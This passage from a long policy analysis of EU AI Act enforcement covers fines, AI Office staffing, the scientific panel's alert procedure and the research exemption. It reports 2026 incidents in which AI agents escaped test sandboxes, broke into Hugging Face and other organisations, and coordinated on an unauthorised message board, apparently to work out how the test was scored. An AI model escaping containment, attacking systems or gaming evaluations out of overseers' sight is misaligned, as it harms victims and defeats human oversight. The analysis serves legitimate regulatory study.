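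Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights that companies have under the EU's general rules on market surveillance. The Commission must state its reasons, explain how to challenge a decision, and normally allow at least ten working days for a response before it decides. Before fining a provider, it must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The draft had proposed 14 days, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The provider can also see the Commission's evidence, but generally only the provider's outside lawyers and experts may read other companies' confidential documents without redactions.

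The Commission can reopen a closed case if a provider breaks its commitments, if the provider's information turns out to be false, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. It has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each information request or other investigative step restarts the five years, up to a total of ten, not counting time spent in court. The August requests may therefore have given the Commission more time to act on the matters they covered.

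Under Article 101, fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The same ceiling applies to refusing information or access to a model as to breaking the Act's other rules on models. Lawfare gives a lower ceiling for those refusals, 1% or €7.5 million, which matches the ceiling in Article 99 for giving misleading information to national authorities. The difference matters because a company with something to hide might choose to pay the smaller fine.

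### Staff and access to models

How far the Office can use these powers depends on its staff, and published figures vary. The New Indian Express reported about 125 staff in October 2026. That figure is probably old, since it matches the Commission's count from the spring, and Agence Europe had reported 140 staff in June, 40 of them working on AI safety. In July a Commission official put the total at 145, with 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has proposed another 38 posts for its enforcement tasks. Fortune described this as an expansion already under way, but the official told Soares that the posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

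These staff numbers are small for the work involved. The compliance team has replies from more than 30 companies to handle, about one company for each member of staff. It must also handle complaints, signatories' reports and the AI systems that the Digital Omnibus moved to the Office. With outside help, the safety team could probably run a few serious evaluations at a time. The Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, partly to support model testing.

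Access to models may be a harder problem than staffing. The New Indian Express reported that the EU waited months to test Mythos, an advanced model from the American company Anthropic, after US export control orders. According to Agence Europe, Anthropic had offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Virkkunen said in June that access to models would become mandatory "where necessary" once the Office's powers took effect in August.

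This is true of the provider's legal duty, but the obstacle in the Mythos case was another government. If the US government forbids an American company to give foreigners access to a model and the Commission demands access, the company must break one law or the other. The Commission could fine the company, which would surely argue that it had no choice. The Commission could also restrict the model in the EU, but that would penalise European users and still leave the Commission not knowing whether the model is safe. An EU official admitted to The New Indian Express that the problem could arise again. Europe's own evaluations of the most dangerous models may therefore depend on American permission when they are most urgent.

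### The dispute over enforcement

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing AI risks, had urged the Commission before August to use its powers early and was one of several organisations behind an open letter on the subject. Chloé Touzet, its policy lead, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She counted only about 35 people working on enforcement and wanted them to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. She said the Office could start with cyber risk but should not neglect biological risks or loss of control just because no visible incident had occurred.

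The Office met the first part of this request by acting within weeks, but it is harder to judge whether it followed the second. The Office asked most of the companies in the August round about copyright. That does not show how it divides its time, because asking a company why it has not published a form takes much less effort than checking how it protects a model from theft.

Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, accepts that the law correctly anticipated agents going out of control, but he is concerned about enforcement. He told The New Indian Express that the Office has nowhere near enough staff for the risks, and that it needs political backing, independence and technical staff to act quickly. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, also thinks the Office needs "far more people and technical expertise".

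The Commission answers that the system works. Regnier called the rules "fully fit for purpose" and said they had already made AI companies hand over information, but declined to give details. Virkkunen wrote that the Commission was ready to take every step necessary to make companies comply. The Commission's request for 38 more posts suggests it shares at least some of the concern about staffing. Its claim that companies have handed over information is plausible, since they have replied, but no outsider can check whether the replies were complete or changed anything.

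Enforcement also depends on political will, and most of the leading providers are American. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. The EU official who spoke to The New Indian Express conceded that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on their technology. That is one anonymous opinion, but it fits the tendency to act too late that is well known in financial supervision. Information requests are among the mildest steps the Commission can take, so the August round is weak evidence of what it would do if it had to restrict a leading American model.

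## The scientific panel's qualified alert

The AI Office may hold back from using its powers because it lacks staff, information or political support, but the scientific panel can push it to decide. If a majority of the 60 experts adopts a qualified alert, the Office has two weeks to choose between using its powers and closing the matter. By late November 2026 there was no public record of an alert, although the panel had already held a special meeting about AI models that had escaped human control.

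### What an alert must contain

The European Commission's *Article 90* gives two grounds for an alert. The panel must have reason to suspect either that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the Article 51 conditions for the systemic-risk class.

Only the first ground concerns danger. The panel could use it for company A's model if it had evidence that the model helps strangers break into electricity networks. The second ground concerns classification, and the panel could use it for company F's widely used model, which stays just below the compute threshold. The panel would need only a reason to suspect that F's model belongs in the systemic-risk class, not proof that it is dangerous. If the Commission then designated the model, F would take on the extra duties.

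"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof. "Concrete identifiable" is stricter, and it probably excludes an alert about agents in general.

An alert must give reasons and include at least:

- the point of contact of the provider;
- the relevant facts and the panel's reasons for the alert;
- any other information the panel considers relevant, including information it has gathered itself.

The first item is awkwardly worded. Article 90 refers to the provider of the "model with systemic risk concerned", yet the danger ground covers any general-purpose model, and the classification ground is meant for models not yet classified as having systemic risk. The sensible reading is that the panel must name the provider of whichever model it is warning about. F might still argue that the panel cannot send an alert about its model on the danger ground until the Commission has classified the model.

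### From a draft to the Office's decision

The procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025).

1. Members draft the alert. They may do so at any time on their own initiative, without the Office's permission. If at least three members ask, the chair may have the secretariat organise a hearing to gather evidence from outsiders. The secretariat must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded, so a hearing could also forewarn the provider.

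2. The panel votes. An alert needs a simple majority of all members, which means 31 of 60. Anyone who abstains or misses the vote in effect votes against. If only 45 members take part, 31 votes are more than two thirds of those cast.

3. The panel sends the alert through a secure channel that the Office must provide. It can later correct, modify or withdraw the alert through the same channel.

4. The Office has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to process it. It may ask for more information, and the alert does not count as complete until that information arrives. The Regulation does not limit how often the Office can ask.

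5. The Office either decides to launch measures under Articles 91 to 93 (an information request, a test of the model or a demand for changes) or closes the alert.

6. If it decides to act, the Office must inform the AI Board first. The Board has no vote on the matter.

7. The secretariat, in consultation with the chair, then appoints a rapporteur (a lead expert) and two contributors from the panel to advise the Commission on the measures.

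The panel must also adopt rules of procedure, including rules for voting by "silence procedure", in which a proposal usually passes unless enough members object by a deadline. The Regulation does not specify whether the panel could adopt an alert this way. If it could, the high threshold would matter much less. The secretariat must agree to the rules, and the AI Office provides the secretariat jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The Office therefore has a say in how the panel votes on alerts sent to it.

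The Office can use most of its powers without an alert, so an alert mainly adds pressure by setting a deadline and forcing a decision. It also gives the Office a good reason to test a systemic-risk model at once.

The Office is under less pressure if it decides to do nothing. The Regulation does not require it to tell the panel why it has closed an alert, or to inform the AI Board. It is also unclear whether the public would find out. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where they would reveal confidential information, but an alert may not count as an opinion or a recommendation.

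There are good reasons to keep an alert's contents secret, at least for a while, since publishing them could reveal a flaw that attackers could use or damage a company over a suspicion that turns out to be wrong. Neither is a reason to keep the panel from learning why the Office closed its alert.

### Asking for data

When the panel wants information from a provider, a rapporteur asks the Office to have the Commission request it. At least a third of the members, 20 of 60, must authorise the rapporteur to do this. The rapporteur must show that the task would be impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The Office then weighs the request against the protection of trade secrets and may refuse it.

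| | Qualified alert | Request for data |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | Members, on their own initiative | The rapporteur for a task |
| Support needed | 31 of 60 members | 20 of 60 members |
| Time limit for the Office | Two weeks from the complete alert | Two weeks from the complete request |
| If the Office declines | It closes the alert and need not give reasons | It must give reasons |
| What the AI Board learns | Any measure, before it starts | Regular reports on requests and decisions |

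Requesting data takes fewer votes than sending an alert, but members who want to prepare an alert on their own initiative may be unable to request data. The Regulation lets them start work without a rapporteur, but only a rapporteur can make the request, and the Commission appoints rapporteurs in consultation with the chair.

Even when a request succeeds, only the rapporteur and the contributors may see what the provider sends, and only for a limited time. Suppose company A's internal test results show that its model can copy itself to other computers. The rapporteur and two contributors could read them, and at least 28 other members would have to vote for the alert based on what those three were allowed to tell them. The restriction protects A, since giving 60 people access to its unpublished results would create a serious risk of leaks, but it may also make the panel's best evidence hard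 to use in a vote.

Members can avoid the problem by collecting evidence themselves, for example by testing a model that anyone can buy access to. This takes time, and the Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors only for tasks that the Office has requested, so members get no fee for working on an alert of their own.

### Who sits on the panel

In its call for applications, the European Commission asked applicants to have a PhD or equivalent experience and to be independent of any AI provider. Under the Regulation, each EU country, and each member of the European Free Trade Association that belongs to the European Economic Area, should have one to three nationals on the panel. Together, these countries must supply at least four fifths of the members, or 48 of 60. The Commission may leave a country out if no qualified national applies, or if including one would leave gaps in the panel's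 expertise.

Kai Zenner, who runs the office of Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, criticised the quotas in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025), before the Commission had chosen anyone. He wrote that national governments, which had to approve the Regulation, had pressed the Commission to include the quotas. He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus could each offer an expert on the most advanced models, and wanted the Commission to use the exception. He preferred people who had tested such models from outside the companies, and researchers in their twenties and thirties who could do the work. He thought earlier EU expert groups had contained too many AI generalists.

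On the list of panel members that the European Commission updated on 5 November 2026, all 27 EU countries have a member and seven have the maximum of three. Eleven members come from outside the EU and the European Economic Area, one short of the limit. They include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning. The quotas are based on nationality rather than residence, so the Commission could meet them with Europeans who had moved to where the research is done. Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l'AI* points out that only one of the three Italian members lives and works in Italy. The other two are at Oxford and Cambridge.

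Zenner's concern about generalists still matters for alerts because the panel covers subjects from law to computer security, and few members can judge a technical claim such as that a model hides its abilities during tests. The specialists who find a problem have to persuade a majority of the panel.

The members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher on AI risk at the University of Cambridge, as chair and Nicolas Moës, a Belgian expert on AI policy, as vice-chair. Formally, the panel recommends candidates and the Commission appoints them.

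#### Ties to developers

A member may not be employed by an AI provider, or have a contract with one, in a way that could affect their independence. The ban applies during the two-year term, so past employment does not disqualify anyone. Miles Brundage, for example, worked at OpenAI until 2024. Members must also declare any interest that others could reasonably see as a conflict, including relevant circumstances of close relatives, and update the declaration when something changes. The Commission publishes the declarations with the members' biographies.

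The ban is harder to apply to members whose employers test models for developers. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, and Hjalmar Wijk comes from METR. Both organisations have tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. The ban applies to the expert's own contracts, so it does not clearly cover a contract between the employer and a developer, but a member should declare that kind of interest.

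Zenner thought that such ties need not be a problem as long as enough members have none and the panel is impartial as a whole. The panel probably meets both conditions, since most members work in academia. That is less reassuring for a single alert, because the few people able to draft one about an advanced model are likely to have worked with its developer. They might be too lenient towards a company that gives them access, or the company might accuse them of using confidential knowledge. Excluding them would remove much of the expertise Zenner wanted and make alerts harder to pass, because the threshold is based on the full membership. If six of the 60 members stood aside, an alert would still need 31 votes from the other 54.

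One panel member, Alessandro Abate, is also the Office's lead scientific adviser, and he was still on the membership list in November. The independence rule does not prevent this, because it concerns AI providers, not the Commission. But the AI Act also forbids members to take instructions from anyone, and Abate, who advises the Office on testing models, would be in an awkward position if the panel voted on an alert that criticised that testing. His one vote in 60 will rarely decide the outcome. He could abstain, but under the voting rule that has the same effect as voting no.

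### The special meeting of 9 October 2026

The summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were the panel's first real test. The Commission called a special meeting on 9 October to discuss loss of control, whether people can still monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen opened the meeting by describing the first information requests, which covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. According to Euronews, OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests.

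The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, says that the panel's experts had contributed since 9 October to the Office's requests on loss of control. The Office asked the two companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what they had changed in their risk assessments and security as a result.

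The Commission's account does not mention a qualified alert, and no other public source reports one. One may still exist, because the Office may not have to publish alerts. But an alert would have added little in October, because the Office already knew about the incidents and was using its powers. Experts who could put questions to the companies through the Office did not need to collect 31 votes first. An alert is more useful when the Office does not know about a risk or does not want to act on it.

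The drawback of the informal route is that the Office decides which of the panel's questions to use, and nobody outside can see which ones it left out. An alert would have put the panel's view on record, at least inside the Commission, and required the Office to decide within two weeks whether to go further, for example by testing the models itself.

The question about effects in the EU could matter for a later alert, because the danger ground requires a risk at Union level and the incidents involved American companies. Evidence that a model had reached computers in several EU countries would make such a risk much easier to show.

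The panel discussed the scope of its initial work at its regular meeting on 23 November, the first held in person. The areas were evaluations; cyber risk; manipulation and socio-technical risks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and loss of control. These largely follow the four compulsory risks in the Code of Practice. Interactions between agents were not a separate area, but the Office invited members to suggest topics for later.

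### The European Systemic Risk Board's "act or explain" rule

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) is the EU's watchdog for the financial system. Under the 2010 regulation that created it, the ESRB can issue a warning when it sees a significant risk to financial stability, and a recommendation when it also wants a particular remedy. It addresses these to those who can act, such as the EU as a whole, national governments or supervisors, but it cannot give orders to a bank.

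Under the "act or explain" rule, anyone who receives a recommendation must tell the ESRB and the Council of the EU what they have done about it, or justify having done nothing. If the ESRB finds the justification inadequate, it informs the Council, and if the recommendation is public, the European Parliament can call in the ESRB's chair to discuss the matter. The rule applies only to recommendations, so a warning alone does not oblige anyone to reply.

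The ESRB has used warnings and recommendations together in its work on housing. In 2016 it warned eight countries about risks in their housing markets. In 2019 it sent recommendations to six of them, which then had to act or explain why they had not. It also warned five other countries for the first time.

A qualified alert is stronger than an ESRB recommendation in that the Office has two weeks to decide, while the ESRB typically allows months or years for a response. But the Office can close an alert without giving anyone a reason, whereas a government that ignores an ESRB recommendation must explain itself. A duty to explain would matter most in the situation officials fear, where the Office is reluctant to confront a large American company. The Office would have to give the panel a technical reason, which the panel has the expertise to judge.

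A duty to explain has two limits: the Office could learn to meet it with standard phrases, and it could not reveal every detail of an ongoing investigation. Sending its reasons in confidence to the panel and the AI Board would avoid most of the second problem.

The ESRB can also warn about a danger that no single firm has caused. In September 2022 it issued a general warning about the EU's financial system, partly because several risks might occur at the same time and make one another worse. It did not have to name a bank, whereas the panel has to name the provider of a model.

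### Three models that are harmless alone

This requirement becomes a problem when the danger comes from a combination. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, finds in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that the governance challenge is moving from models to agents and that a local failure could spread across organisations and borders. The UN panel could make such a general finding, but an Article 90 alert has to be about a model.

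Suppose a cyber-attack on small hotels takes three steps: finding a flaw in their booking software, writing a program that exploits it, and running the program against thousands of hotels without being blocked. Company A's model is good at finding flaws, company D's at writing programs and company F's at running them. Each succeeds at its own step 60% of the time and at each of the other two steps 5% of the time. If the steps are independent, a single model completes the attack with a probability of

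0.6 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0015, or 0.15%.

If agents built on the three models share the work, the probability is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, or 21.6%.

The combination is 144 times as likely to succeed as any one of the models alone. A and D have each tested their own model and found the risk acceptable, and F had no duty to test. A panel member who runs evaluations professionally buys ordinary access to all three, connects them and finds that about one attempt in five succeeds.

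The panel could send one alert that names only D's model. D would reply that its model fails 99.85% of the time and poses no risk. The panel could answer that D should have considered interaction with other AI systems, because the Code of Practice lists it as a source of risk. That argument is reasonable if D has signed the Code but weaker otherwise.

The panel could also send one alert that names all three models and gives three contact points. Article 90 refers to "a general-purpose AI model" in the singular, but it sets only the minimum contents of an alert, so it does not clearly forbid naming more than one model. The Office might accept such an alert, or treat it as incomplete and ask for a new version.

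The panel's safest option is probably to adopt three alerts on the same day, each naming one model and presenting the same facts. Each would meet the wording of Article 90, and together they would describe the combination. The alert about F should also use the classification ground, in case F argues that its model is outside the systemic-risk class. The Office might still assess each alert separately and close all three because each model looks harmless by itself. It would therefore help to put the joint result of 21.6% first in every alert.

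If the Office agrees to act, it may not need measures against all three providers. If D added a safeguard that cut its model's success at writing such programs to 5%, the probability for the combination would fall to 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.018, or 1.8%. An equally effective safeguard at A or F would lower the probability by the same amount, so the Office would have to choose which company must add one, and the Act has no rule for making that choice.

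The panel cannot issue an alert about the builders of the agents or the platform on which they meet, because neither provides a model. The panel can help a national authority that supervises the builders, but only if the authority asks. If the builders replaced D's model with an equally good one from company G, the probability would return to 21.6%, and the panel would need 31 votes for a new alert about G.

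## The agent incidents of summer 2026 and the exemption for research

The break-ins that the scientific panel discussed on 9 October happened while AI companies were testing their models. The AI Act excludes most of the research and testing that a company does before it releases a model, and in early December 2026 lawyers still disagreed about whether the Act covers the incidents. By then, according to press reports, the Commission was close to opening formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic.

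### The break-ins

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyber-attacks. It meant to keep them in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published in August.

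The agents ran on two OpenAI models. *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, an article in the Portuguese business newspaper ECO, puts their number at more than 700. METR, which investigated the attack independently, found that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another during the test and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. METR concluded that they mainly seemed to be trying to work out how the test was scored.

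At the end of July, Anthropic said that its models had broken into three other organisations during tests, as AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported. Some of these tests dated back to April. According to KultureGeek (2026), a French technology site, Anthropic's testing partner Irregular had set up the environment wrongly, giving the model real internet access instead of a simulation. Anthropic said the attacks used fairly simple methods. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Anthropic's models had not needed to overcome a barrier, because people had left it open by mistake.

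Other developers had similar incidents. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that Google disclosed one on 18 September, in which a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. She also writes that OpenAI models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Commission has conceded that OpenAI did not file a report on the May incident, although Soares says the Act required one.

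### From voluntary documents to a possible formal probe

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about the summer incidents before they made them public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, which cites Reuters. An official said at the time that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally. The Digital SME Alliance, a European association of small technology companies, told Soares that Europe's response to the Hugging Face attack had been "silence".

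Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported on 12 October that Virkkunen had named both companies in an interview as recipients of formal information requests. Until then the Commission had confirmed only that more than 30 firms had received requests. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies over the hacks and had found the documents they supplied voluntarily insufficient.

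Accounts differ on what the October requests covered. Bloomberg reports that the Commission asked in October about a series of episodes in which models had breached other organisations, and whether any of those organisations were in the EU. Virkkunen's account suggests that the detailed questions came later. She told journalists in Lisbon on 9 November that on 6 November the Office had sent both companies "specific questions" about the incidents. If these were the first detailed questions, they came almost four months after the Hugging Face attack.

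According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, she said the Office needed them because the companies had filed incident reports but the Commission still lacked a complete picture. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them, what effects they had had in Europe and what the companies had changed since. She said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes seemed not to know what their own agents were doing.

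More worryingly, although the Office can fine a company that hides an incident, it cannot obtain a report about one the company has not noticed. Virkkunen also made clear that other companies had had incidents. Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, reports that she mentioned Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models in her speech to the scientific panel. Yet she said the November questions were addressed specifically to OpenAI and Anthropic. Those two companies may be a sensible place to start, but the Office can hardly get an overall view of these incidents by asking only them.

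KultureGeek reports that the Commission received the replies on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, but that the decision might be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent information requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not yet announced any proceedings.

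The sources also told Bloomberg that, although the Act has exemptions for research, the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument avoids some of the problems with the Commission's public statements but has others.

### What the exemption covers

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development on AI systems and models before a provider places them on the market or puts them into service. The provider must still comply with other EU law during this work, and the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Article 3's definition of "general-purpose AI model" likewise excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before their release.

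There are good reasons for the exemption. Developers and universities build many models that no customer will ever use, and regulating every experiment would waste effort. Companies also need to be able to look for dangerous abilities in their models. The Act itself requires adversarial testing of the most capable models, so it encourages tests like OpenAI's cyber test. If companies risked a fine whenever such a test went wrong, some might test less thoroughly. But it would be odd for a law to require dangerous tests without regulating how companies contain them.

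Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a blog post that summarises the Euronews article. He added that lawmakers never anticipated agents escaping during tests. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not settled how far the Office can use its powers over a model that a company has yet to release. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a product reaches the market.

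The wording of Article 2(8) favours Scannell. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, which Article 3 defines as the temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, in order to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic set out to do that, although their agents attacked real companies. Anthropic's case comes closer because its model had access to the internet throughout, but only through an error. The Commission could say that a company should not be better off for testing on the real world by accident than on purpose. That is a fair argument about what the law should cover, but it is weak support for applying the current definition to these tests.

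Scannell's argument also applies only to models that were not yet on the market. Anadolu Agency reported that the models in Anthropic's incidents were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and Opus 4.7 is a commercial product. If Anthropic was already offering one of these models in the EU when it ran a test, the exemption would not cover that test, even if Anthropic regarded it as research. The Commission has asked which models were involved, and the companies' answers could decide some of the cases before anyone has to interpret the exemption.

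### Does an escape end the exemption?

The Commission has explained its position in three ways. In September, it told Soares that the duties for advanced models apply throughout a model's life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". In early October, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission can enforce the Act "starting from the testing phase" if a provider loses control in a way that affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express. A week later, an unnamed official took a more restrictive view, telling Euronews "We won't enforce in the testing phase" but adding that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

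According to the September account, OpenAI had duties during the test whether or not any agent escaped, but according to the official, the escape is decisive. They can both be right if the duties always apply and the Commission has chosen to enforce them only after something has gone wrong in the EU, which would be a reasonable way to use a small staff. But the escape would then explain only the Commission's priorities, and the Commission would still need another argument for why the research exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover the test.

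The Act's text gives little support to the idea that the escape itself makes the Act apply. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies it in the EU for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. It puts a system into service when it supplies it to a deployer for first use, or uses it itself, in the EU for the system's intended purpose. When an agent breaks out of a test, nobody has supplied it to anyone, and attacking Hugging Face was not its intended purpose. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that such an agent had been put into service, and that seems right.

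The comparison with a virus weakens the Commission's case. A laboratory that lets a virus escape has not put a product on the market either, but laboratory safety rules can cover the escape because they apply to the laboratory's work from the beginning. Article 2(8) appears to prevent the AI Act from applying to AI research in the same way.

The Act does have one rule that depends on effects in the EU. It covers companies based elsewhere if the output of their AI system is used in the Union. The Commission might call an attack on European customers an output, but victims do not "use" an attack in any ordinary sense. A company could also still rely on the exemption for testing.

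Effects in the EU matter more once the Commission has shown that the company had a duty to assess the danger. The Act's definition of systemic risk requires a significant impact on the EU market, and Bot Mutiny reports that the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU. This would help the Commission show that the danger was systemic.

### The duty to assess risks from development

Article 55 is a better basis for a case, because the systemic risks that providers must assess and reduce include those from a model's development. "Development" would be a strange word to include if the Act covered nothing before release. The notification rule also supports this reading, since it can apply while a provider is still training its model.

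Under Recital 115 of the Act, a provider should track and report a serious incident that the "development or use" of its model has caused. Recital 97 adds that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations, but it repeats the exception for research before release. Recitals can guide the interpretation of an article but cannot override it, so these two do not decide the question.

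The companies could reasonably answer that "development" refers to work that continues after a model's first release, such as further training and updates, which would give the word a meaning that does not conflict with the exemption. They could add that Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models, and that the definition leaves out models still in research. A court would have to choose between a broad exemption and a specific duty, and its choice is hard to predict.

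The Commission may not need to win that argument, because it could use the test as evidence when judging the risk assessment of a model released later. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told The New Indian Express that developers must have dealt with safety risks by the time a model reaches the market. If OpenAI offers one of the two models in the EU, it has to show that its risk assessment is adequate. An assessment that ignored the Hugging Face attack would clearly be inadequate, since the Code requires both loss of control and cyber-attacks to be assessed.

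The Commission could also argue that some models under test were not new. It says a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, so several versions trained further from the same run could count as one model. Suppose company A sells a model and is testing a more capable version built on the same run. The Commission could say that the model is already on the market, so the exemption has ended for every version. This would bring many tests under the Act, because developers can make several releases from one run. But this is the Commission's interpretation, and a court might see a much more capable version as a different model.

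The outcome therefore depends heavily on what a company was testing:

| What company A was testing when its agents escaped | Does the exemption protect A? |
|---|---|
| A new model that A never releases | Probably, unless a court gives Article 55 priority |
| A new model that A later releases in the EU | Probably for the test, but not for an inadequate risk assessment at release |
| A new version of a model already on sale | Unclear; it depends on whether the two count as one model |
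| A model already on sale | No |

The most troubling case is a model that its developer never releases. A company could keep its most capable model for internal use, let agents built on it do real work and remain largely outside the Act, although an escape would be just as harmful as one involving a released model. The exemption protects a company less as its model gets closer to customers, but an agent can reach other companies' computers long before the model reaches customers.

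The Act's duties for models already applied in July, but its article on fines took effect only on 2 August, after the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's disclosure. EU law does not allow an authority to impose a penalty that did not exist when the conduct took place. A fine would probably have to be based on conduct that continued or happened after 2 August, such as a company's continued failure to correct a risk assessment or a misleading answer to the Office's questions. ZDFheute's *Künstliche Intelligenz*, an explainer by a German public broadcaster, puts the maximum fine for OpenAI at just under €400 million, based on figures for 2025.

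Neither company is publicly known to have cited the exemption as a reason for refusing to answer. Both have already sold models in the EU and signed the Code, and they could be fined for refusing. The legal dispute may therefore stay unresolved until one of them challenges a formal Commission decision.

### The gap that four lawmakers see

Brando Benifei, Axel Voss, Kim van Sparrentak and Michael McNamara, four members of the European Parliament from different political groups, think the Act leaves people unprotected. They argue that its rules do not apply to the research, testing or development phase, and they want the EU to adopt the AI liability law that the Commission has shelved. Benifei's view carries some weight because he helped negotiate the Act. The Commission rejects the claim, relying on its argument about effects on the internal market.

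The lawmakers are right about the wording of Article 2(8), but "unprotected" goes too far. The exemption requires companies to respect other EU law when they test. If OpenAI's agents took the personal data of Hugging Face's European customers, the EU's data protection law could apply, whatever stage of development the models had reached. Pandit also points to the EU's cybersecurity rules.

A liability law would make it easier for victims to claim compensation after an attack, which ZDFheute describes as the lawmakers' aim, but it would not let the AI Office inspect a test environment before an agent escapes. It might make companies more careful, though only if victims could find out whose agents had attacked them.

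Existing liability rules are also hard to apply in these cases. Gori points out to Soares that, under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product against its will. An AI company could truthfully say this about almost any escape. Gori asks whether a company should only have to say that it did not want the escape, or whether regulators should look at what it did to prevent one. The second option is close to the risk assessment that Article 55 requires.

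Pandit's more immediate proposal to Soares is to check whether OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their commitments under the Code, which include reassessing risks after serious incidents and adding safeguards when risks are no longer acceptable. He also wants regulators to spell out what they could require, such as cutting a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem. The Office can already check the commitments under its monitoring powers, but a voluntary code cannot extend the scope of the Act. If a company broke a commitment during a test that the exemption covered, the Commission would have evidence of poor practice but possibly no breach that it could fine.

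Market pressure is one reason not to leave the matter to the companies. At a summit in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said that global competition was so intense that companies seemed not to be investing enough time and resources in testing, according to The Straits Times' *AI worms, ‘major’ incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit*. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, suggested at the same event that developers should probably test new models offline first. Offline testing would remove much of the danger without any new law, but a company that does it alone takes on costs and delays that its competitors avoid.

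### Hundreds of agents, one provider

The Hugging Face attack is a real example of interaction risk, since about 700 agents worked together in a way that OpenAI had not intended. But they all ran on OpenAI's models, in a test that OpenAI had set up, so OpenAI could examine every agent's records and shut them all down, and the AI Office had to question only one company. The case tests whether the Office can supervise a provider that has lost control of many agents, but not whether it can supervise agents from several providers.

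Anthropic's incidents involved its partner Irregular, which configured the test environment. The Office can require Anthropic to explain what happened, but its power to request information covers model providers, so it would have to rely on Irregular's cooperation or on Anthropic's account of what Irregular did.

Four days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's finding that its own agents were probably responsible. During that time Hugging Face knew about the attack, but OpenAI had the evidence of who had carried it out. If the 700 agents had run equally on models from five companies, each company would have had records of about 140 agents, and the messages between them would have been scattered across five sets of logs. Each company might have reported a small incident, or failed to notice one, and the Office would have had to recognise that the separate reports described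 a single attack.

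## Moltbook and the legal definition of systemic risk

The agents that attacked Hugging Face all ran on one company's models. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, agents built on models from many companies read and answered one another's posts. That makes Moltbook a good test of the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) of the AI Act. The definition determines which dangers the providers of the most capable models must assess, and which the AI Office can test those models for.

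### A social network for agents

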